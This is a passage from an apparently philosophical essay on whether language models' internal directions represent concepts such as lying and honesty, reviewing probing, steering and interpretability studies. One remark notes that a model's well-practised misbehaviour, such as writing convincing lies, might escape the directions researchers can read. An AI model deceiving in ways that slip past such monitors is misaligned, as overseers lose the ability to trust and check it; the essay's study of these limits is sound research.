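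A harder test used one swap with several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those that fit China. A proponent of a conceptual-role account would look for this pattern, since different computations take the same state as input and each produces a different answer. The swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

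Other uses of the same information bypassed these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. All four tasks used the fact that the passage was Spanish, but only the first two depended on the "Spanish" direction. Similarly, a model might use one state to call something a lie and others to write a convincing lie. The researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not involve the directions they can read.

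They also compared their directions with ordinary concept vectors, which they made by taking the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Their word directions could account for only 6 to 7% of such a vector's variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remaining 93% at equal strength did so only 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the word directions for their effect on words, so these directions were bound to have some advantage in a test of naming. The spider and France results are better evidence, because the word that changed there was not the one they had swapped.

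The researchers also tested the idea that a direction's role depends on the components that use it. Attention consists of many separate units called heads, and the researchers identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing these directions from one position in the text to another. In one task, they injected a concept and asked the model to report it. Switching off those heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Although the injected vector was the same each time, it largely lost its role in the model's reports without the heads that carried it onward.

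### Naming an injected concept

That task comes from Jack Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic, who told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked what they detected. The models correctly reported some injections and seldom reported one when none had occurred.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows awareness of internal states. A model could pass by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that the oddity came from its activations. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it. With only the two original answers available, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt,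 Llama was near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is a strong objection to claims about introspection, but it matters less for whether a model has a concept. People can have the concept of an elephant without knowing how the thought of one got into their heads, and we shouldn't require a model to know this either. The model's ability to name what was injected is the relevant evidence, because a bare report that something is wrong would be the same for elephants and lightning.

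The evidence on naming is mixed. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models detect an injection but cannot identify the concept. But in Anthropic's experiments with its word directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials. When "lightning" was injected into the user's message, the model produced the word only when reporting what it had detected, so the vector did not simply force the word out. The choice of vectors may explain part of the disagreement, because Anthropic's were the most closely tied to words. Naming tests only whether a model can get from a state to its word, so a model could pass with "lie" and still draw no conclusion about what Ann believed.

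### Holism

If every inference involving a state helps to fix its content, any difference in belief becomes a difference in concepts. Suppose Carla thinks it is fine to lie to spare someone's feelings, and Dan thinks that lying is always wrong. They draw different conclusions from "Ann lied", so on this view they have different concepts of lying, and their argument about whether lying is wrong isn't really a disagreement. The problem is worse for language models. A single training step slightly changes a great many inferences, so a model would have none of the same concepts afterward, and it would never share a concept with the people who use it.

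The natural reply is that roles need only be similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this assumes what it should explain. To compare the role of "lie" in two minds, one must first match up its neighbours, such as "belief" and "blame", but matching those raises the same problem. Piantadosi and Hill see a possible way out in work by Lample and colleagues (2017), who aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without knowing in advance which words matched. The method compares the whole pattern at once, so it doesn't require shared neighbours to start from. It gives a measure of similarity, but it can't determine how similar the roles must be for Carla and Dan to be talking about the same thing.

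### Role and reference

Ohm's law, V = IR, has the same form as f = ma. Voltage is related to current and resistance as force is related to mass and acceleration, so this part of their inferential roles can't distinguish voltage from force. More physics helps, because resistance heats a wire and mass does not. But a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam suggests that even a complete internal role would not always distinguish two concepts. Putnam imagines a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical from water. Before anyone knows chemistry, people there make the same inferences about this liquid as people on Earth make about water, yet they are talking about a different substance.

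Block replied that content has two factors, the state's role inside the head and its relation to the world. That relation might be a causal link or a function that selection gave the state. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in the first factor but share the second, since both refer to Venus. "Water" on the two planets shares the first factor but differs in the second. Harman preferred a single factor, and extended the role to include what people perceive and do. Piantadosi and Hill are closer to Harman, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for "water" but not for "justice".

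Fodor and Lepore objected that nothing in a two-factor theory makes the two factors match, so a state could have the inferential role of one concept and the connections to the world of another. The objection has some force against a theory of human thought, but in a language model such a mismatch could actually occur. A "lie" state might lead to all the right conclusions about belief and blame, yet be activated mainly by a hesitant tone. A two-factor theorist can describe that case accurately, and would test the state's role by steering it and checking the conclusions, and its connections to the world by varying truth, belief and tone in the input.

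### How much of the role is enough

Peacocke avoids holism by requiring only some of the inferences. Carla and Dan can then share the concept of a lie, because its possession condition doesn't include views about whether lying is wrong. But someone has to specify which inferences it does include, and even experts disagree. Some philosophers hold that a lie must be meant to deceive, while others count bald-faced lies, which the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. If the possession condition included the intention to deceive, philosophers who count bald-faced lies as lies would lack the concept of a lie.

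Mistakes alone don't show that a thinker lacks a concept either. Bertolazzi and colleagues note that people also tend to judge arguments valid when they like the conclusion, but we don't infer from this that people have no concept of validity. It would be unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard on the same evidence.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose that learners possess concepts to different degrees, measured by how much information a learner still needs from outside to pick out a concept, compared with how much the concept contains. They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types in nearly all of that information. With a program that has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, someone only has to press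 the buttons in the right order, which takes about 57 bits, or 0.01% of the total. The second program therefore possesses the book almost completely, even though both programs can display exactly the same texts.

For a language model, this suggests measuring how much prompting it needs before it treats cases of lying correctly. By this measure, a model that needs only the word "lie" has the concept more fully than one that needs a page of definitions and examples. But the measure assumes that we can tell when the model has picked out the right concept. A model could take "lie" to mean any false statement, without further prompting, and classify Ann's mistake about the timetable as a lie.

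## Whether probes and steering find the same direction

Informational accounts of content rely on what a probe can read from a model's activations, and use-based accounts rely on what happens when a researcher changes those activations. If a model has a single honesty direction, the same vector should work well for both probing and steering, and both accounts are about that direction. Researchers often assume this when they steer with a vector taken from a probe. If the best vector for reading honesty differs from the best one for changing it, there may be no single direction whose content the accounts can disagree about.

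### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two vectors are related at the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has turned the text so far into an activation h, and it has a vector u for every word in its vocabulary. A word's probability depends on the dot product of the two:

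P(word) ∝ exp(h · u(word))

For any two words, it follows that:

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (u("queen") − u("king"))

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else about the output stays the same. For gender, "king" and "queen" are a counterfactual pair, as are "man" and "woman", because the words in each pair differ only in gender. If the differences between such pairs all point the same way, their shared direction g works as a probe: the higher h scores on g, the more probable "queen" is relative to "king". A trained probe might also detect things that happen to accompany gender. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, it would partly detect French. The vector g avoids this because it comes from pairs that differ only in gender.

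The steering vector s comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding s to h should make "queen" more probable relative to "king", without affecting the choice between "king" and "King" or between English and French. Park and colleagues prove that s must then satisfy two conditions:

s · g > 0, and s · g′ = 0

Here g′ is the probe for any concept that can vary independently of gender. The gender steering vector s must be perpendicular to every such probe, but it needn't be parallel to the gender probe. If the gender probe were (1, 0) and the French probe (0.6, 0.8), s would have to point along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from the gender probe.

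But such angles depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose someone doubled the first entry of every activation and halved the first entry of every word vector. The model's predictions would stay the same, but a steering vector would need its first entry doubled, and a probe its first entry halved, to work as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that steering vectors and probes are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. To match one with the other, a researcher has to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

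Park and colleagues choose one that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They call it a causal inner product:

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀC⁻¹g′

C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and which entries vary together. The steering vector then follows from the probe:

s = C⁻¹g

If one rescales the space so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product, the two vectors coincide.

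The result assumes that a causal inner product exists, that there are as many independently variable concepts as the activation has dimensions, and that any two of these concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the word is French must give no information about its gender. Even under these assumptions, one number per dimension remains free. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

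*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tested its theory on LLaMA-2-7B. For 26 of 27 concepts, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. Adding increasing amounts of the gender steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most probable next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular arrangements found in this line of work appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't, which weakens this evidence.

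The theory also mostly doesn't apply to honesty. It covers only the last step, while researchers usually probe and steer in the middle layers. It also requires pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Lee and colleagues note the same difficulty for the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

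### Correlated noise

In the middle layers, researchers have only labelled activations to work with. Suppose that honest and dishonest texts differ on average by (1, 0), so honesty raises the first entry by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both are higher for longer texts. The covariance matrix of this noise is:

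Σ = [1 0.8; 0.8 1]

The difference-of-means vector is (1, 0). If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best linear probe is:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8)

The probe's direction is about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. A long text tends to have a high first entry whether it is honest or not, and the second entry indicates how much of that is due to length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry reduces the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the average scores of honest and dishonest texts stays at 1. If half the texts are honest, the probe's accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

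A sound engineer does something similar with a second microphone that picks up only the hum of the air conditioning. Subtracting that hum from the main recording makes a speaker easier to hear, but the subtraction isn't a feature of the speaker's voice, and nobody would reproduce it to imitate the speaker.

Steering with (1, 0) turns the average dishonest activation into the average honest one. Steering with the probe's vector, (1, −0.8), also lowers the second entry, whose average is the same in honest and dishonest activations. A researcher can't tell from the activations alone which vector will steer better, because that depends on how the later layers use the two entries. If they use only the first entry, a push along the probe's vector has 78% of the effect of an equally long push along (1, 0). If they subtract 0.8 times the second entry from the first, as the probe does, it has 28%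 more effect than the push along (1, 0).

The two vectors are still closely related. Multiplying the probe by Σ, the covariance of the activations, gives (0.36, 0), which points along the difference of means. Park and colleagues' formula also gets from a probe to a steering vector, but it uses the inverse covariance of word vectors. Different vectors for reading and steering are therefore compatible with a single underlying pattern.

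### Comparing the two roles in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the roles in three open models: LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They built a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means Δμ:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The term λI adds λ to the variance of every entry, which makes the correlations matter less. In the two-entry example, the direction is (1, −0.8) when λ is 0 and (1, −0.4) when λ is 1, and it approaches (1, 0) as λ grows.

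They estimated the directions from true and false answers to questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, and from positive and negative Yelp reviews. They measured steering by how much a push along each direction raised the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones. Because a harder push has larger effects overall, they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

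Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension. At that setting, a random example with the property scored higher than a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 cases.

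For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better than the difference of means. That advantage shrank in Qwen and disappeared in the other two models once the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference of means affects behaviour. In the two-entry example, this assumption means that later layers use only the first entry.

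They also transferred the vectors from each model to the others, using linear maps between activation spaces, fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. The difference-of-means vectors kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that models are more alike in how a property can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak, because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. Scores close to the maximum also make the probes look more alike than they are. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes transferred better than the steering vectors in only nine cases.

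Even probes trained to predict the same thing may find different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a developer's instruction to answer in the JSON data format and a user's request for plain text. They trained three kinds of linear probe to predict which instruction the model would follow. At their best layers, the probes were right 81%, 97% and 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarities between their directions were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically have a similarity close to 0.02.

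On the four conflicts used for steering, Llama followed the developer in 13.2% of its coherent answers. The vector that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. The average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised it to 53.0%. None of the four did nearly as well alone. Averaging probably helps because it cancels what is specific to a single conflict, such as JSON or verb tense, and keeps what the conflicts share.

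Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aggregate and conquer* that detection and steering vectors "can be very different". Their drawing shows two elongated clouds of points, where the direction that separates the clouds differs from the direction that moves points from one cloud to the other. In their experiments, however, directions found through detection also worked for steering. They trained non-linear classifiers on the activations of each layer, extracted the direction that most affected each classifier's predictions, and added these directions throughout the model. This turned English answers into Chinese ones and Python programs into JavaScript. They found this surprising, because telling English from Chinese is trivial and there is no obvious reason why a vector that does so should also help a model translate.

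On the programming task, vectors from classifiers and regressions also beat the difference of means, the opposite of what Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest. The two experiments are hard to compare because Beaglehole and colleagues steered at many layers and had GPT-4o grade the finished programs, while Sadeghi and Becker steered at one layer and measured shifts in probability at a fixed level of side effects. Together, the experiments suggest that probe vectors often steer, but that a good probe may be a poor choice for steering.

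### Storing a feature and reading it

A feature could also have separate vectors for probing and steering by design. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) divide the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about storage and a claim about access in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Storage is linear if the activation h is a weighted sum of representation vectors, one for each feature, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. Access is linear if every feature also has a probe vector b that approximately recovers its weight z, so that b · h ≈ z. The probe vector for "cat" must therefore have a dot product of about 1 with the representation vector for "cat" and about 0 with the one for "happy", but the two representation vectors needn't be perpendicular to each other. Sparse autoencoders learn both kinds of vector, so the Golden Gate feature had one vector for measuring how active it was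 and another for amplifying it.

Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular. Their dot product must stay near 1, so at least one of them must then be long. If they were 80 degrees apart, the product of their lengths would have to be nearly 6. If no vector is much longer than 1, each feature's two vectors must be nearly identical.

Reading features linearly also takes more dimensions than storing them linearly. Suppose a text activates at most k of a network's features at once. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k if later layers can use any method to read the features, but roughly with k² if they must use dot products. A network could therefore store more features as directions than linear probes could read accurately. In such a network, steering along the representation vector for honesty might work even though every linear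 probe for honesty did badly.

### Steering around a circle

Some features have no single direction to probe or steer. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied how models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. When they moved an activation around the circle, the model's answer changed predictably. Yao and colleagues point out that such circles are still compatible with a version of the linear representation hypothesis that allows features to occupy planes.

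If the seven days are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), a probe pointing at Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Probes in other directions have similar trouble. No fixed steering vector can move every day forward by one, because that takes a rotation. For example, adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives a point far outside the circle, on the side of Thursday that faces Wednesday.

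Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path cut across the inside of the circle formed by the curve, and the probability jumped between days that aren't next to each other. In some tasks, unrelated words became more probable than any of the expected answers.

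To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers added up their distance from the model's ordinary answers over the whole path:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order. The paths they found lay closer to the fitted curve than straight lines did. They intervened at layer 28 of 32, where activations may already resemble the coming answer, so some of this agreement is unsurprising, and earlier layers would be a harder test.

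Both paths started and ended at the same activations, so a researcher who checked only the endpoints would have missed the difference.

### When reading and steering come apart

A model may represent honesty even if a given vector fails to steer it towards honesty. The vector may point the wrong way because of correlated noise, or the model may represent honesty with a shape that no single vector can follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues would have found almost no effect if they had tried only the vector that separated the outcomes best.

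Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reliably switched the language of a model's output. Deleting it left some information about language, so the direction was probably part of a broader representation. A more informative test would replace the whole activation with one from a matched text. If the output still didn't change, the choice of direction couldn't be the reason, although the model might still have the same information at other positions.

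An informational account can accommodate readable properties that don't affect the output, which *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls "epiphenomenal". It has more difficulty identifying which direction has the content. In the two-entry example, the score along (1, −0.8) carries all the information about honesty that the activation contains. But if the researcher used texts of equal length and the correlation disappeared, the best direction would become (1, 0). The direction that has the content would then have changed with the dataset, although the model was the same. It is better to say that the whole activation carries the information and that a probe is one way to extract it.

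A use-based account depends on which direction the later layers read, and this may match neither the probe nor the steering vector. Successful steering does little to identify that direction because, as in the toy model of truth and tone, any vector that isn't perpendicular to it has some effect. Harding's tests are better suited to this problem because they require an edit to affect every plausible probe for the property.

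If a teleosemantic account is right, we should expect two vectors for each feature. In Garg and colleagues' terms, earlier layers produce a feature by adding its representation vector, and later layers consume it by reading along a separate vector. Training could have selected these two vectors because they worked together. A researcher's probe is only an estimate of the direction that best separates one set of texts, so a mismatch between it and the steering vector is weak evidence that the pair lacks a function acquired through training.

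On a conceptual-role account, what might count as a concept includes the computations that produce and use a state. A state is the concept of Monday partly because it leads to Tuesday when the question is about the next day. Arranging the days in a circle preserves that relation, while giving each day a separate direction might not. Honesty could also be represented in relation to similar concepts. If a model arranged deceptive, tactful and blunt answers along a curve, steering straight from deceptive to blunt might never produce a tactful answer.

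## Whether a steering vector acts through the concept it is named after

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the examples they made it from. For example, they call the difference-of-means vector between right and wrong answers a correctness vector. Adding this vector may make right answers more probable without acting through correctness, because right answers have other things in common. For instance, a competent model usually gives them a higher probability than wrong ones even without steering. A vector that raised the probability of whichever answer was already most probable would therefore favour right answers on most questions.

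The researcher in the toy model of truth and tone made this kind of mistake, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people also make it with real models.

### Correctness or probability

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions named after correctness, safety and social bias follow the probabilities the model itself gives to answers. They call all the texts a model could write that reach the same answer to a question an answer basin. For example, all the worked solutions to a maths problem that end in 12 belong to the basin for 12. The basin's mass is the total probability of these texts, so if the model would reach 12 in about 70 of 100 attempts, the mass is about 0.7.

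For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured mass by the model's preference among the answer letters, averaged over different orders of the options. They then trained two probes to score right answers above wrong ones, one on pairs in which the right answer had much more mass and the other on pairs in which the wrong answer did. The labels were accurate in both cases. The baseline was to pick the answer whose words had the highest average log-probability. On new questions, the first probe beat this baseline and the second did worse, in all four models and on all three datasets.

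Yu and colleagues trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to give the higher score to the one with more mass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B gave its top score to the right answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the baseline and 25% for guessing. The probes for the other three models were right 70 to 83% of the time, and their baselines 56 to 65%.

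The baseline is rather weak because it scores each answer without showing the model the other options, while the masses used in training come from a model that sees them all. This difference may explain some of the probes' lead. But the main point, that a probe can pick out right answers without having learned from one, doesn't depend on that lead.

The steering experiment used one model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers made a vector from right and wrong answers to questions where the model gave the right answer more probability. Adding the vector favoured the right answer on new questions of the same kind, but favoured the wrong answer on questions where the wrong answer started out more probable.

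An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose steering multiplies the log-odds of an answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.5, where p is the answer's probability. If a right answer starts at a probability of 0.7, its log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.27 and its probability rises to 0.78. If it starts at 0.3, its log-odds are negative, so multiplying them by 1.5 lowers them from −0.85 to −1.27, and its probability falls to 0.22.

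Suppose a steering vector makes a model more confident in whichever answer it already prefers. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.7 on 80 questions and 0.3 on another 20, steering could raise its average probability from 0.62 to 0.67. The model would still prefer the same answer to every question, and it would be more confident in the wrong answer on 20 of them. A researcher who reported only the average would appear to have found a vector for correctness.

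A vector that acted only on correctness would add the same amount to the right answer's log-odds on every question. If it added 0.42, an answer at 0.7 would still rise to 0.78, but one at 0.3 would rise to 0.40. A real vector might do some of both:

change in log-odds of the right answer = β + γL

Here L is the right answer's initial log-odds, β is the effect of correctness, and γ is the effect of the model's existing preference. In the invented example, β is 0 and γ is 0.5. The reversal in Gemma means that γL outweighed β when L was negative, but β may still have been nonzero. One could measure β by steering on questions where the model is undecided, since L is then zero.

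A more favourable reading of these results is that the direction represents what the model takes to be true. Some wrong answers would score higher on such a direction than others, because the model finds them more plausible, so a probe could learn the direction from wrong answers alone. When the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one, it has probably mistaken that answer for the truth, so strengthening its opinion would strengthen the mistake. The results therefore count against the direction representing *correct according to the answer key*, but not against it representing *correct according to the model*. We shouldn't expect any direction to match the key on questions where the model doesn't know the answer. To tell the model's opinion apart from mere probability, researchers need cases where a model is likely to say something it has marked as false, such as when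 it is playing a character.

All four models are small, and most of the tasks were multiple-choice. Yu and colleagues also tried maths problems that a fifth model solved by reasoning freely. On these, a probe trained on pairs in which the right answer had less mass chose a correct solution 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a probe trained on the opposite kind of pair. The effect was weaker but did not reverse.

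### A rival vector as the control

A Kantian and a utilitarian might both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. A vector that makes a model reason like a Kantian therefore has to change the model's reasons, not just make it talk about ethics.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To make each vector, they recorded a model's activations under an instruction that defined one framework and asked the model to apply it, then subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction to give a decision and explain it. They steered the models on moral dilemmas, and another language model scored each response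 from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and, separately, for utilitarian reasoning.

Their competing-target test compares each vector with its rival on the same score:

specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

They averaged this over the two frameworks, and decided in advance that a difference below 1/12 of a point would be too small to be useful. Asking for one framework in the prompt instead of the other changed that framework's score by 0.74 to 0.98 points. Using one vector instead of the other made less difference, with an upper confidence bound that was never more than about 0.05. At the higher steering strength, 5 to 31% of responses were word-for-word identical whichever vector they used. In Llama, none of these matched the unsteered response, so both vectors had changed the response in the same way.

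This happens because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors consist mostly of a part they share. Suppose the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian one is (4, −1). Their average, (4, 0), is the shared part, and half the difference between them is (0, 1). This half-difference accounts for 1 of the 17 units of squared length in each vector, or about 6%. In the real models it accounted for 5 to 8%, and the shared part resembled the vector for a request to apply an ethical framework without saying which.

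Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less. Each moved responses towards its own tone, and the pair passed the test in all three models when each vector was scaled to twice the length of the average difference it came from. Steering vectors can therefore pass the test.

Researchers more often compare a steering vector with a random one of the same length, but this can't show that its effect is specific to the named concept. Similarly, if a plant food labelled "for roses" makes roses grow faster than plain water does, testing whether it suits roses in particular would still require a comparison with the same company's tomato food.

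Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20 because it makes the model apply some ethical framework, and by another 0.01 because that framework is Kant's. If a random vector raises the score by 0.02, the Kantian vector beats it by 0.19. But the utilitarian vector also makes the model apply an ethical framework, so it raises the Kantian score by 0.20, only 0.01 less than the Kantian vector does. Testing more random vectors would make the 0.19 figure more precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the effect is specific to Kant.

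This reasoning assumes that the general effect is equally large for both vectors. If the Kantian vector had a larger general effect, it would look more specific than it is on the Kantian score, and the utilitarian vector would look less specific than it is on the utilitarian score. Averaging the two comparisons removes most of this error.

The main experiment used at most half of the vectors' natural length, which may have been too weak, so Xu and Sun repeated the test at the natural length and at twice that. Even then, no pair made from framework and neutral instructions achieved more than about a sixth of the effect of prompting. The scoring is a bigger worry, because a second language model's scores for Kantian reasoning agreed only weakly with the first's, although they led to the same conclusions about the vectors.

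### Steering that works on average

The reversal that Yu and colleagues found is easier to understand given earlier evidence that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. On several datasets, the vector made the intended answer less likely for almost half of the questions.

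Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had assigned the intended answer to "A" and "B" equally often, so the vector could not simply stand for a letter, but steering still worked better towards "B" on one dataset and towards "A" on another. Balancing the examples removes a bias from the vector's average, but the rest of the model can still respond differently to the two letters.

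Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions across 36 datasets, and on 3 to 50% of the questions in individual datasets. They also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, for example with or without instructions and worked examples. These vectors performed about equally well, but the cosine similarity between two of them could be as low as 0.07. If several quite different vectors are all named "honesty" because of their average effect, that effect can't identify one of them as the model's honesty direction.

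Steering worked best on datasets where the differences between matched examples all pointed in roughly the same direction. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

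SNR = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance within the two groups)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. A further test used artificial activations generated from known directions to check how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the closeness of that match. This supports the idea that steering fails when the examples are too noisy to reveal the direction.

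But a high ratio means only that something separates the two groups cleanly. In the artificial data, the researchers knew that the named feature separated them, but in real data a different feature could. Yu and colleagues found that right-minus-wrong differences were longer and more consistent when the gap in mass was larger, so a vector that tracked mass could score well on the same measures. Clean separation is therefore a reason to expect the vector to work, but it doesn't indicate that the vector works through the named feature.

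Researchers could test the two explanations of backfiring against each other with data they already collect. If noise causes backfiring, none of a question's rival properties should predict whether steering backfires on it. If the vector tracks the model's existing preference, steering should backfire mainly on questions where the model prefers the other answer.

A steering vector sometimes fails even though the model has the relevant information. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) took the last step of a model's computation, which turns activations into word probabilities, and applied it to the activations of earlier layers. Steering worked better when this gave the right word more often at some layer, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. It worked well for continents and hardly at all for whether a number was odd or even. In the middle layers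 of Gemma-2-2B, small non-linear networks recovered the right word more than 70% of the time, but the model's own last step never did, and steering had no effect there.

Billa explains that steering works when the vector already points towards the right words in the model's output. This helps in choosing a layer, but it makes a success harder to interpret. A vector that turns "London" into "Paris" may have changed which city the model represents internally, or may only have made the word "Paris" more likely. Follow-up questions, such as which river runs through the city, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

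### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Even a direction that carries the right information and changes the output in the right way may not be one the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x through three internal units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first contains x but does not affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

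A probe along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 can read x perfectly, because of the first unit. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces its score on v with the score from a run on 5. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network had received 5. The direction passes a reading test because of the first unit and a steering test because of the second, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

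They report a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", using information about which name came first. They trained a direction to control this information in one component of a middle layer. Copying the component's score on that direction from a sentence with the names swapped removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, while copying the component's entire activation removed none of it. When they took out the part of the direction that later computation ignores, copying the score on what remained removed only 14%.

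The same study also found a direction that passed these checks, in the residual stream (the running total of all the layers' updates). Copying it was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, and removing the ignored part of the direction made little difference.

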